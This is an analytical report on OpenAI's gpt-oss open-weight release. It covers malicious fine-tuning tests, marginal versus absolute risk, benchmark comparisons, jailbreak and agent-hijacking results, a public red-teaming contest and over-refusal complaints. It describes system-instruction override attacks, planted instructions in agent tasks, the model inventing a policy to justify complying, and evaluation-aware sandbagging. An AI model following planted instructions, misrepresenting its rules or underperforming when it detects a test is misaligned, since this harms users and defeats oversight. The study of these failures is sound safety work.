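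The company has also had to apply the Framework to more capable models. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the first general-purpose model released with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold in that field. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was by then rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and the new version could include numerical thresholds. Figures may also appear in the documentation for individual models, as the 36.4% did for gpt-oss.

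### Peer review

ICLR accepted the paper by Wallace and colleagues for its 2026 conference. This further outside check came too late to influence the release. The conference's listing and the published proceedings include the abstract but not the referees' reports, which ICLR handles separately on the website OpenReview. Acceptance alone does not show whether the referees questioned the assumed attacker, the comparison with o3 or the missing thresholds.

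The referees probably had access to less material than METR, because OpenAI kept the altered weights and much of the training data private. Wallace and colleagues also left the final determination of risk to the Preparedness process, so even a demanding review of their paper would not have covered the Safety Advisory Group's decision.

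## The argument for releasing the weights

OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss comes down to two claims about danger, which it made in the model card and in the paper by Wallace and colleagues:

1. The absolute claim: even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss stays below High in biology and cybersecurity. The main evidence is that it generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.
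2. The marginal claim: gpt-oss adds little to what people can already do with other open models.

Absolute risk is the harm a model could do regardless of what else is available, while marginal risk is only the harm its release adds. A model can be acceptable on one measure and unacceptable on the other. Releasing a fairly weak model may still add risk if it is the most dangerous one anyone can download, and a very dangerous model adds little if an equally dangerous one is already public.

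In the model card, OpenAI attributes the absolute claim to the Safety Advisory Group, which accepted it after reviewing the fine-tuning tests. The company presents the marginal claim as its own finding, without mentioning the group. The Preparedness Framework did not require a marginal claim, because its conditions for deployment apply to models that reach High. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it can do little about an open model after publishing it.

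The absolute claim depends on a narrow margin in biology, since METR describes o3 as close to High. OpenAI had just treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution. Treating ChatGPT agent as High but not gpt-oss is consistent if the threshold lies between o3 and ChatGPT agent. But OpenAI has not published the threshold, and it resolved the uncertainty in favor of gpt-oss, which it could not withdraw after release.

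Both claims are about harm, but the case for release also depends on the benefits. In the model card, OpenAI gives most attention to health. On HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, compared with 59.8% for o3, and OpenAI argues that open models could help most where privacy and cost limit the use of hosted ones. OpenAI also avoided training the model's reasoning text directly, so that researchers can study whether monitoring this text reveals misbehaviour. It does not try to weigh these benefits against the harm, so even if both claims are true and the harm is small, readers still have to decide whether the benefits justify it.

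### Scores against other open models

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the percentage scores from Wallace and colleagues' main biology chart. The helpful-only copy of gpt-oss had no web browser, so it is the closest match to how OpenAI tested the rivals. The fully altered copy had a browser and the extra biology training.

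| Test | gpt-oss, helpful-only | gpt-oss, fully altered | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | 62.5 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 67.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

An attacker can use a different model for each task, so gpt-oss should be compared with the best rival on each test. On the long-form questions, two rivals already scored higher than the fully altered gpt-oss, although Wallace and colleagues consider the differences to be within the noise. On tacit knowledge, the altered gpt-oss scored about one point higher than Kimi K2. These two tests support the claim that gpt-oss adds only marginally to what rival models can already do.

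The debugging tests support it less well. The fully altered gpt-oss led the best rival by 4.4 points on ProtocolQA and by 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench, a lead that Wallace and colleagues call statistically significant. Even the original gpt-oss, with its refusals intact, beat all three rivals on TroubleshootingBench. But that test has only 52 questions, so a 7.3-point lead is about four more correct answers, and another set of procedures might have given a noticeably different gap.

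Debugging was also the skill on which gpt-oss scored too low to reach High. The tests that best support the absolute claim are therefore the ones on which gpt-oss improved most on existing open models. Those models had scored low, since even gpt-oss answered only about a quarter of the TroubleshootingBench questions correctly.

From these results, OpenAI concludes in the model card that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues, also at OpenAI, write that it "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". Neither document defines a significant advance, so a reader can accept all the scores and still disagree with OpenAI's conclusion.

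OpenAI tested the marginal claim only in biology. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 alone, which is a reasonable way to test the absolute claim. But OpenAI's published results do not show whether gpt-oss was the best open model for hacking in August 2025.

### An uneven comparison

OpenAI gave gpt-oss advantages over the other open models. It did no malicious fine-tuning on R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, and it ran them without browsing on the tests in the table. When one of these models refused to answer, the researchers used jailbreak prompts and kept sampling until it answered. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what these models could do in the worst case.

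This bias works against OpenAI's marginal claim, because holding the rivals back makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. A fairer test would probably have shown a smaller lead. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that a rival that outscored gpt-oss despite these disadvantages really was more capable.

Browsing and biology training added 2 to 9 points to the helpful-only copy's scores, depending on the test, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If the rivals had gained as much, gpt-oss would have fallen behind the best of them by about 14 points on the long-form questions, 8 on tacit knowledge and 1 on ProtocolQA, but would still have led by 5 on TroubleshootingBench. The assumption of equal gains is only illustrative, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to browse and the rivals might have responded differently.

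If this bias made OpenAI underestimate the rival models, gpt-oss added less risk than it appeared to, but the open models already in circulation were closer to High than OpenAI's scores suggest.

The marginal claim is also weaker than it looks, because Wallace and colleagues measured marginal risk only by test scores. They concede that how easily a model can be fine-tuned and run, or how often it invents facts, could also matter. Unlike the far larger Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b fits on one processor. Someone with a single processor could use Kimi K2 only through a hosting company, which could see the questions. For that person, gpt-oss added private access to a level of ability that had previously required much more hardware. A group with the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's simulated attacker would gain much less, since it could afford to run either model.

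### A standard that rose before release

At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking only came out in July, and OpenAI writes that it added both to the comparison "partway through our process".

SecureBio had already finished its tests, so its results cover neither model. Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research service apparently built on DeepSeek's R1, to estimate how much browsing could help an open model. They did this instead of adding a browser to each rival, and outsiders do not know exactly how Perplexity had modified the model.

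Against R1-0528 alone, the fully altered gpt-oss led by 7.0 points on tacit knowledge, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench, and trailed by 2.9 on the long-form questions. Adding Kimi K2 to the comparison cut the tacit knowledge lead to 1.1 points, and adding Qwen3 Thinking increased the long-form deficit to 5.3. The leads on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench didn't change, because both added models scored below R1-0528 on those tests.

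OpenAI wrote that its comparisons "confirmed" that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art because Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 had already advanced so far. The published scores support this for knowledge about threats and viruses but not for diagnosing failed experiments.

The dates also show that when developers judge a release by its marginal risk, a competitor's release can make their own easier to justify even though their model has not changed. Developers can then cite one another's releases in turn, each adding a little more risk.

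### When small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They warn that a series of open releases could gradually push the frontier to High or Critical without any clear jump, so they want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

Suppose that High lies 12 points above today's best open model on some test, and that developers regard any gain below 5 points as insignificant. If each new release is 3 points better than the best open model before it, the fourth reaches High, even though each developer could truthfully say that its model had added only 3 points. Smaller gains would only delay this. At 1 point per release, the twelfth model would reach High.

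Noisy measurements make such steps hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues report confidence intervals several points wide on some tests, so all four developers might report that their model was no better than the existing ones.

The example treats every point as equally harmful, which is probably wrong. If High marks the level at which novices start to succeed in making a weapon, the last 3 points would add far more harm than the first 3. A developer who could measure marginal harm directly would notice this at the fourth release, but one who compares only scores would not.

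The most direct reply is to set an absolute limit, so that the fourth developer must hold back its model because it reaches High, however small the step. OpenAI's absolute claim includes such a limit. The Framework's fixed 2021 baseline in biology has a similar effect, because it does not rise when a competitor publishes a better model.

An absolute limit has weaknesses of its own:

- It binds only the developers who adopt it. OpenAI's policy has no force over Moonshot or DeepSeek.
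- Once another company crosses the limit without comparable safeguards, the Framework's clause on marginal risk may let OpenAI relax it.
- A published model can improve after its release. In the example, the third model is only 3 points short of High, and better training methods or tools could close that gap without a fourth release.

Malicious fine-tuning is meant to deal with the last problem by estimating in advance what capabilities users could add. It gives only a lower bound, so a cautious developer would set its limit some way below High. The margin is hard to choose because OpenAI's own training added as much as 9 points to the helpful-only gpt-oss on one test but only 2 on another.

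Some would reply instead that restraint by one company achieves little, because if a competitor will publish an equally capable model next month, withholding this one delays that capability by a month. That may be correct for each company separately, but if four companies all reason this way, their releases will together reach High. The reply is also weaker for a company whose model leads in some skill, as gpt-oss did in debugging, because nobody has yet published an equivalent.

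Gradual progress gives society time to adapt. Like OpenAI in 2024, Wallace and colleagues call for stronger defences, including more investment in resilience to biological and cyber threats. They also want methods that prevent users from fine-tuning a model for dangerous tasks. They doubt that safe open releases can continue without new approaches, because even small open models may reach High capability if progress keeps its current pace.

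### Open models a year later

By mid-2026, the strongest open model was close to the best hosted ones on general tasks. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, K3 generally scored higher on Moonshot's own benchmarks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

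Outside rankings were similar. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests by the evaluator Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for coding the front end, the part of a website or app that users see. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks earlier. K3 had been available for only hours, and Axios cautioned that early results might overstate its reliability on real work.

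These rankings suggest that open models trailed closed ones by weeks or months in general ability. But the rankings measure which answers people prefer, and open models may lag further behind in dangerous skills. In one cybersecurity evaluation with 41 test cases, K3 reportedly never achieved arbitrary code execution, which means running code of its choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models achieved it in 20 cases on average.

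No developer or government appears to have publicly judged that an open model has reached OpenAI's High level or the equivalent in another company's policy. That is weak evidence that none has. To judge K3 as OpenAI judged gpt-oss, someone would have to fine-tune it for harmful uses, test it and publish the findings.

There is reason to suspect that the strongest open models are near OpenAI's threshold for High capability in at least one field. GPT-5.4 already had safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, and K3 outscored the later GPT-5.5 on most of Moonshot's benchmarks. However, the code execution results suggest that open models are not near the threshold in hacking. The case is stronger in biology, where OpenAI already treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, but general benchmarks cannot establish whether open models are near that level.

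The marginal claim has become easier to defend for gpt-oss, because someone looking for a dangerous open model in late 2026 can find stronger ones. K3, however, would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory at half a byte per parameter, or about 18 processors of the kind that runs gpt-oss-120b. The absolute claim still depends on the training methods and tools OpenAI used in 2025.

The two claims could now lead to opposite decisions about a new release. A model as capable as K3 would add little risk beyond K3's, so the marginal claim would support publishing it. But if tests found that the model was High, the absolute claim would fail, and a developer that kept to an absolute limit would have to withhold a model no more dangerous than one people could already download for free.

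### What laboratories and governments say after Kimi K3

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reported in late July that the Trump administration was weighing a much blunter limit, a ban on Chinese open models, to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and protect America's lead. A ban could restrict what American companies use, but it would come too late to address absolute risk, because it could not recall the copies of K3 already released or stop attackers abroad from running them.

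Many American companies opposed the idea of a ban. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", whose signatories included Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft published a longer list of signatories that included OpenAI. Huang wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". This is a stronger claim than OpenAI made for gpt-oss, which was only that the added harm was small. When journalists asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a ban, he said that "having more models is a good thing".

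Forlini doubted that everyone weighing in was acting purely on principle, since they all had a business interest in preventing a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies such as Replit build their products on other developers' models. OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer.

However, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", Scientific American reported. His concern was the dominance of open models rather than whether a particular release would help someone build a weapon.

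Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban as protectionist and ineffective. But he disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He preferred limits on chip exports to China, measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and stronger safety testing of all models, open and closed. Universal testing comes closest to the absolute claim in OpenAI's 2025 argument, because it would apply to a model no matter how many similar models were already public.

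China's president, Xi Jinping, took the opposite position from Washington at a conference in Shanghai that month, calling for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Chinese laboratories also have a commercial reason to publish their weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told Scientific American that US export controls have left them short of computing power, and that publishing weights lets them use the hardware of outside hosting companies. This gives a laboratory short of computing power a strong incentive to publish its best model, whether or not its rivals publish theirs.

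The Trump administration was also finishing a voluntary framework under which companies would submit their most advanced models for government review before public release. Forlini wrote that it was unclear how the administration would enforce it.

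## What happened after the weights were published

OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning to test what a hostile expert could turn gpt-oss into. Most people who download the models presumably use them unmodified, and the gpt-oss model card reports separate tests for that case. OpenAI ran these on both model sizes and compared the results mainly with o4-mini.

### Default behaviour

OpenAI sent the models requests for content its policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes, and had another language model grade the answers. The score is the share of answers graded as not unsafe. On the standard set of requests, gpt-oss-120b scored at least 96.7% in every category, generally within a point or two of o4-mini. OpenAI's recent models all score so high on this set that the results no longer distinguish them, and OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing them.

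A harder test set uses long conversations closer to those OpenAI sees in its products. gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in nine of its eleven categories, tied in one and did worse only on violent wrongdoing. Both gpt-oss models did worst on advice about non-violent crime, where about a third of their answers were unsafe, as were about a third of o4-mini's.

The table gives a selection of the scores. For the first four rows higher is better, and for the last two lower is better.

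| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations about violent wrongdoing (% not unsafe) | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 |
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime (% not unsafe) | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Keeping system instructions secret (%) | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Keeping to system instructions when a user tries to override them (%) | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (% answered wrongly) | 78.2 | 91.4 | 75.0 |
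| PersonQA, questions about people (% answered wrongly) | 49.1 | 53.2 | 36.1 |

The models were clearly worse than o4-mini at following system instructions. Companies that build products on gpt-oss use a system message to set rules for the model, and OpenAI trained the models to put those rules above the user's requests. In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to trick the model into saying it. The trick worked on the smaller gpt-oss model more than a third of the time and on o4-mini about one time in twelve.

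OpenAI wrote that it did not know the reason. It warned that developers may be less able to stop jailbreaks of gpt-oss through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. It also noted that developers can fine-tune the models to be more robust. They can, but this leaves the work to people who may have no experience of it.

The models also make up facts. On SimpleQA, without a web browser, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of questions wrong and 17% right, and declined to answer about 5%. The smaller model got 91% wrong and hardly ever declined. o4-mini did little better than the larger model on this test, though it did much better on questions about people. OpenAI noted that browsing reduces the errors. So many confident errors would hinder a novice seeking dangerous knowledge offline, but they are equally a problem for everyone else.

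OpenAI did not train the models' reasoning text directly, so that text can contain made-up claims and language that breaks OpenAI's policies. OpenAI advised developers to filter it before showing it to users.

### Tests by outsiders

An early outside test supported OpenAI's account of how well gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago's XLab, spent about 15 hours trying to make gpt-oss-20b give harmful answers and concluded on LessWrong that it was "exceptionally robust" to jailbreaks that rely on prompts alone. They noticed that the model's reasoning often referred to its "policy" when it refused, and that it sometimes made up an entirely new policy when it complied with a harmful request. Fifteen hours is a short test, but gpt-oss-20b was the more useful model to check for weaknesses because it had done slightly worse than the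 larger model on most of OpenAI's own jailbreak tests.

The results are much worse when the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) measured how often attacks made agents do something harmful. gpt-oss-120b carried out harmful instructions 70.0% of the time when they came directly from the user and 32.8% of the time when an attacker planted them in material the agent handled. The paper found gpt-oss substantially less safe than all the proprietary models it tested, including GPT-5.2 running on the same agent software.

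This is consistent with OpenAI's score of about 98% against known jailbreaks because the harmful requests took different forms. gpt-oss-120b did relatively well when the harm was obvious, as with requests for plainly malicious code, where attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time. It did badly when attackers presented stealing passwords or weakening access permissions as routine work. OpenAI's published default tests mostly used obviously harmful requests.

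The US government has also tested gpt-oss, but only for comparison with DeepSeek's models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, compared three of them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on "U.S. frontier models" to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

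The 8% in CAISI's announcement is a combined figure for the American models, so gpt-oss could have done worse. If CAISI averaged all four equally, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, and that only if the other three refused everything. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models. If that is the range between models, gpt-oss complied with at most 12%, but it could also be the range between kinds of request. Either way, gpt-oss resisted this attack far better than R1-0528. The hijacking result is harder to apply to gpt-oss, because CAISI may not have counted it as a frontier model.

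The announcement also had a political purpose. In it, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates", and CAISI was looking for faults in DeepSeek's models, not in gpt-oss. When CAISI looked closely at ChatGPT agent, it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker could have combined with a hijacking attack to control the computer systems the agent was using, according to OpenAI. There does not seem to be a comparable government study of gpt-oss from CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute.

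Most of the other outside work also attacks the released models through prompts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a paper from December 2025, compares an automated method of finding harmful prompts with three human experts and other baselines. Its main target was gpt-oss-20b, chosen partly because the model's reasoning is visible and people can run it locally. In 2026 the networking company Cisco, which sells security products, used prompts to test both gpt-oss models and two later models that OpenAI derived from them. Such tests matter to a company offering gpt-oss to customers, but they don't show what a fine-tuned copy could do.

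### The red-teaming contest

On the day of the release, OpenAI also opened a public red-teaming contest with $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the aim was to attack gpt-oss-20b and find new weaknesses in it. MCML's notice *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 5,900 people entered in over 600 teams. MCML is a German machine learning centre, and one of its members took part. The judges chose ten winning entries and gave several others honourable mentions.

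Several successful entries concerned the weakness OpenAI had already reported, that the models don't reliably recognise whose instructions take priority. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the blogger ndurner, who received an honourable mention, described the model's handling of competing instructions as "brittle". After the closing symposium, ndurner reported in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that one winning entry, by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., got round the instruction hierarchy by misleading the model about its own policy. This fits what Roe and colleagues had seen, since a model that decides by reasoning about its policy can go wrong if it is mistaken about what the policy is.

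Shuo Chen and his team studied the same general problem, safety that depends on reasoning, in the top-20 entry that MCML announced. They called for protections that do not rely on the exact template used to format a conversation for the model. Holistic AI, an AI governance company and one of the ten winners, argued in its press release that developers need to govern the whole agent system as well as the model. The company sells software for doing that, but the DTap results give its argument some independent support.

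ndurner also reported that the model behaved inconsistently when it seemed to recognise a test, and says the judges praised this as work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging". Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. If the effect is real and common, scores from obvious tests could misrepresent how the model behaves in ordinary use. But this is one contestant's result on the smaller model, and it doesn't show that the altered copies of gpt-oss-120b held anything back in OpenAI's capability tests.

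The contest and XLab's 15 hours of work do not conflict much, because XLab tested how hard the model was to break with ordinary effort, while the contest rewarded hundreds of teams for finding something new. Together they suggest that gpt-oss-20b resisted familiar attacks but that determined people could still find new ones that worked.

*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes the contest as another change in how the field evaluates models alongside rapid product releases. Its timing fits awkwardly with OpenAI's reason for the July delay. Altman had said the release would be irreversible, yet the largest search for flaws began on the day the weights came out. A contest open to thousands needs a public model, and OpenAI may have judged that jailbreaks mattered little when attackers could train the model to stop refusing. But it could have run a smaller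 version earlier with vetted testers.

### The complaint that the models refuse too much

Many users had the opposite worry. Roe and colleagues reported some hostility from the open-source community, which generally felt that gpt-oss was "too safe to be useful", or that safety training had damaged its performance everywhere except in a few areas covered by benchmarks.

OpenAI's default safety tests count any answer that is not unsafe as a success, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. The model card has no test of how often the models refuse harmless requests, so OpenAI's figures don't show whether gpt-oss got some of its good scores by refusing too readily.

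The indirect evidence is mixed, and somewhat against the complaint:

- Outside the long-form threat questions, the released gpt-oss refused little or nothing in OpenAI's biology and hacking tests.
- It came close to o3 on health conversations, a sensitive subject where a model that refused too readily would probably have lost marks.
- In the DTap tests it completed 61.7% of harmless agent tasks, which the researchers considered competitive.

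None of these tests resembles ordinary use of a chatbot. People who wanted violent fiction, or blunt advice on a legal but sensitive matter, could have met many refusals that the benchmarks in the model card would not measure. Some complaints may also have been about something other than refusals, since users who got poor answers because the models know few facts could easily have blamed the safety training.

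The claim that safety training damaged the models' abilities is also hard to check. Wallace and colleagues found that general ability stayed the same when they trained the refusals away, which suggests that the refusals were not reducing it, but earlier training could still have caused damage. A proper test would compare gpt-oss with a version that never had the safety training, which OpenAI has not published.

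If the models refuse too much, this mainly affects people who would not bother to remove the refusals or would not know how.

### Altered copies and misuse

People have since published altered versions of gpt-oss that no longer refuse, as Wallace and colleagues expected.

There seems to be no documented case of anyone causing serious harm with gpt-oss. The nearest thing is PromptLock, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment) that the security company ESET reported in August 2025. It used a copy of gpt-oss-20b to write its malicious scripts. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and ESET had not seen it in real attacks. Still, it illustrated OpenAI's 2024 warning about hackers running a model on their own hardware.

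The lack of known cases is weak evidence about the danger, because OpenAI can't monitor gpt-oss as it does its hosted models. Investigators who recover a phishing message or a piece of malicious code usually can't tell which model wrote it, and someone may have renamed or retrained the model. gpt-oss has been widely downloaded. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a later Moonshot model, it found that K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss in the first month after release. By the same figures, gpt-oss had at least about twice as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek R1.

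Severe harm in OpenAI's sense would also be rare even if the release had made it more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that gpt-oss had doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance of a year without one would then fall only from 99.9% to 99.8%, so such a year would be almost no evidence about whether the release had raised the risk. Quiet months are better evidence about frequent, smaller harms such as fraud, but investigators find those hardest to trace to a particular model.

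### Malicious fine-tuning after gpt-oss

OpenAI released its next open-weight language models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on 29 October 2025. They are versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained further to classify content. A developer gives the model a written policy, and the model reasons about whether a message breaks it. OpenAI did not repeat malicious fine-tuning for these models. It had trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data, so *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) concludes that the earlier worst-case work "cross applies".

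That conclusion is sensible for this release. Anyone who wanted to train a model for harm could already start from gpt-oss, so the new weights gave them almost nothing extra, even if OpenAI had been too optimistic in August. A repeat would still have been useful to check whether newer training methods could get more out of gpt-oss than the first round had, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

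The ordinary safety scores of the new models illustrate how further training can unintentionally weaken refusals. The smaller safeguard model fell from 74.4% to 65.7% on long conversations about violent wrongdoing, from 96.0% to 91.6% against known jailbreaks on non-violent crime, and from 63.9% to 51.2% at resisting attempts to override its system instructions. The larger model kept its system instructions secret 99.3% of the time, up from 83.2%, but did worse in most categories of the long conversations. OpenAI does not recommend the safeguard models for chat and ran these tests only because people might use them that way.

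Companies that host gpt-oss could use one of the safeguard models to check users' messages. In OpenAI's hardest internal test, where a model had to judge a message correctly under several policies at once, the larger safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the original gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI does not appear to have published another general open-weight language model since gpt-oss. Its listed releases from July 2026 on include GPT-5.6 and several GPT-6 models, but no open-weight language model. It has therefore not had to decide whether to repeat the exercise on a stronger model.

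Other developers do not seem to have taken up the method before their own releases. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking ability, agents' resistance to hijacking, or safeguards, so Z.ai is unlikely to have published results of training the model for harm.

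CAISI did not do this either. It ran all its tests with each model's built-in refusals in place. Because users can remove refusals from open weights, it called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This probably matters less for hacking, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards, though training the model specifically for hacking might still have improved its performance. The assessment leaves more unknown about biology, because CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore can't show how much a fully cooperative version would help someone.

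Researchers were studying hostile fine-tuning before OpenAI's paper. Casper and colleagues cite *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), which Eric Wallace, later the first author of OpenAI's study, wrote with Danny Halawi and others. They also cite SafeTuneBed, a toolkit for benchmarking how well safety training survives fine-tuning. That line of work mostly tests whether a model's refusals survive fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI measured what the model could do without them.

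Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have reproduced that measurement. It is expensive and the training data is private. Developers also have a reason not to try, because a bad result would make their own release hard to defend. The Singapore Consensus called for such analysis, but more than a year after gpt-oss, the only published examples still seem to be OpenAI's own.

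## What the extra weeks changed

OpenAI has not published a timetable of its safety work on gpt-oss, but outsiders can reconstruct part of one from the documents of 5 August. These compare gpt-oss with models whose release dates are public, and their reference lists give the dates when staff opened certain web pages. This evidence places some of the work before the July postponement and some after it, but leaves several of the most important steps undated.

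### Work under way before 11 July

Wallace and colleagues accessed two online sources of hacking challenges on 16 May, eight weeks before Altman postponed the launch for the second time. They were the website of CSAW, a student security competition, and a database of challenges from New York University. The access date only shows that somebody opened the pages, but it is reasonable to infer that the researchers were already collecting material or drafting the paper by then, perhaps for their trial of malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini.

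SecureBio's biology tests are firmer evidence. They compared an altered gpt-oss-120b with R1-0528, which DeepSeek released at the end of May. According to Wallace and colleagues, SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. Kimi K2 came out on 11 July, so the tests took place within a window of about six weeks. By the day of the postponement, OpenAI had therefore trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b for harm, and an outside organisation had tested it.

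So when Altman asked for time to run "additional" tests, OpenAI already had some worst-case results. On average, the altered copy had done about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. That would have been a sensible reason to examine biological risks more closely before an irreversible release. But OpenAI has not said that SecureBio's results influenced the decision to wait.

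The outside review of OpenAI's method probably also began before the postponement, though this is an inference. METR writes that OpenAI ran its fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' recommendations. If that applies to all the fine-tuning, the reviewers gave their advice before SecureBio had an altered copy to test, and so before 11 July. The virology test is further evidence, because OpenAI lists the switch to its newest version among the changes it made on the reviewers' advice, and SecureBio's completed work already included that version.

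Neither clue is conclusive. OpenAI may have altered one copy for SecureBio, consulted the reviewers afterwards and then trained a better copy. It would then have shown METR preliminary results for o4-mini when it already had a fine-tuned gpt-oss, which is possible but odd. It may also have answered the request about virology by reporting results that SecureBio already had.

The time limit on the reviewers' advice does not settle the question. They could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days. Counted from Friday 11 July, that period ends on 31 July, three working days before the release, so OpenAI may have planned the delay to fit the work. But an earlier start fits equally well. If the reviewers had sent their advice on 20 June, the period would have ended on 11 July, allowing for the 4 July holiday, and OpenAI could have launched the following week as planned. In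 that case, the postponement might mean only that the work had overrun.

### Work inside the 25 days

Only the comparisons with Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were certainly run during the delay. Willison dates the Qwen model to 25 July, so OpenAI ran its biology tests on it in the eleven days before the release. The comparisons took little work, since OpenAI did not fine-tune either model.

Staff were also still writing. Wallace and colleagues give ChatGPT agent's High rating as a reason to look closely at biology and cite its documentation of 17 July, so they wrote at least that passage during the delay. On 1 August they opened a page about Cybench, the benchmark they used to decide when to stop the hacking training. That could mean the training was still going on in late July, or only that they were completing a reference. On 4 August, the day before the launch, OpenAI staff opened a page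 cited in the model card.

The table sorts the known changes by how well outsiders can date them. Most appear in OpenAI's list of the reviewer recommendations it adopted.

| Change | Inside the delay? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Biology comparison with Kimi K2 | Yes, documented | The model came out on 11 July |
| Biology comparison with Qwen3 Thinking | Yes, documented | The model came out on 25 July |
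| Clearer reporting of refusals, expert baselines and the assumed attacker | Partly, inferred | Staff were still editing in August |
| TroubleshootingBench, the new test of unpublished laboratory procedures | Partly, inferred | Its results include both new rivals, but nobody has dated its construction |
| Extra training data on finding errors in procedures | Unknown | It followed the reviewers' advice, which has no date |
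| Corrected ProtocolQA test and new runs of all models | Unknown | Same |
| Choosing among several next steps in hacking challenges | Unknown | Same |
| Newest version of the virology test | Probably not, inferred | SecureBio had finished its tests before 11 July |

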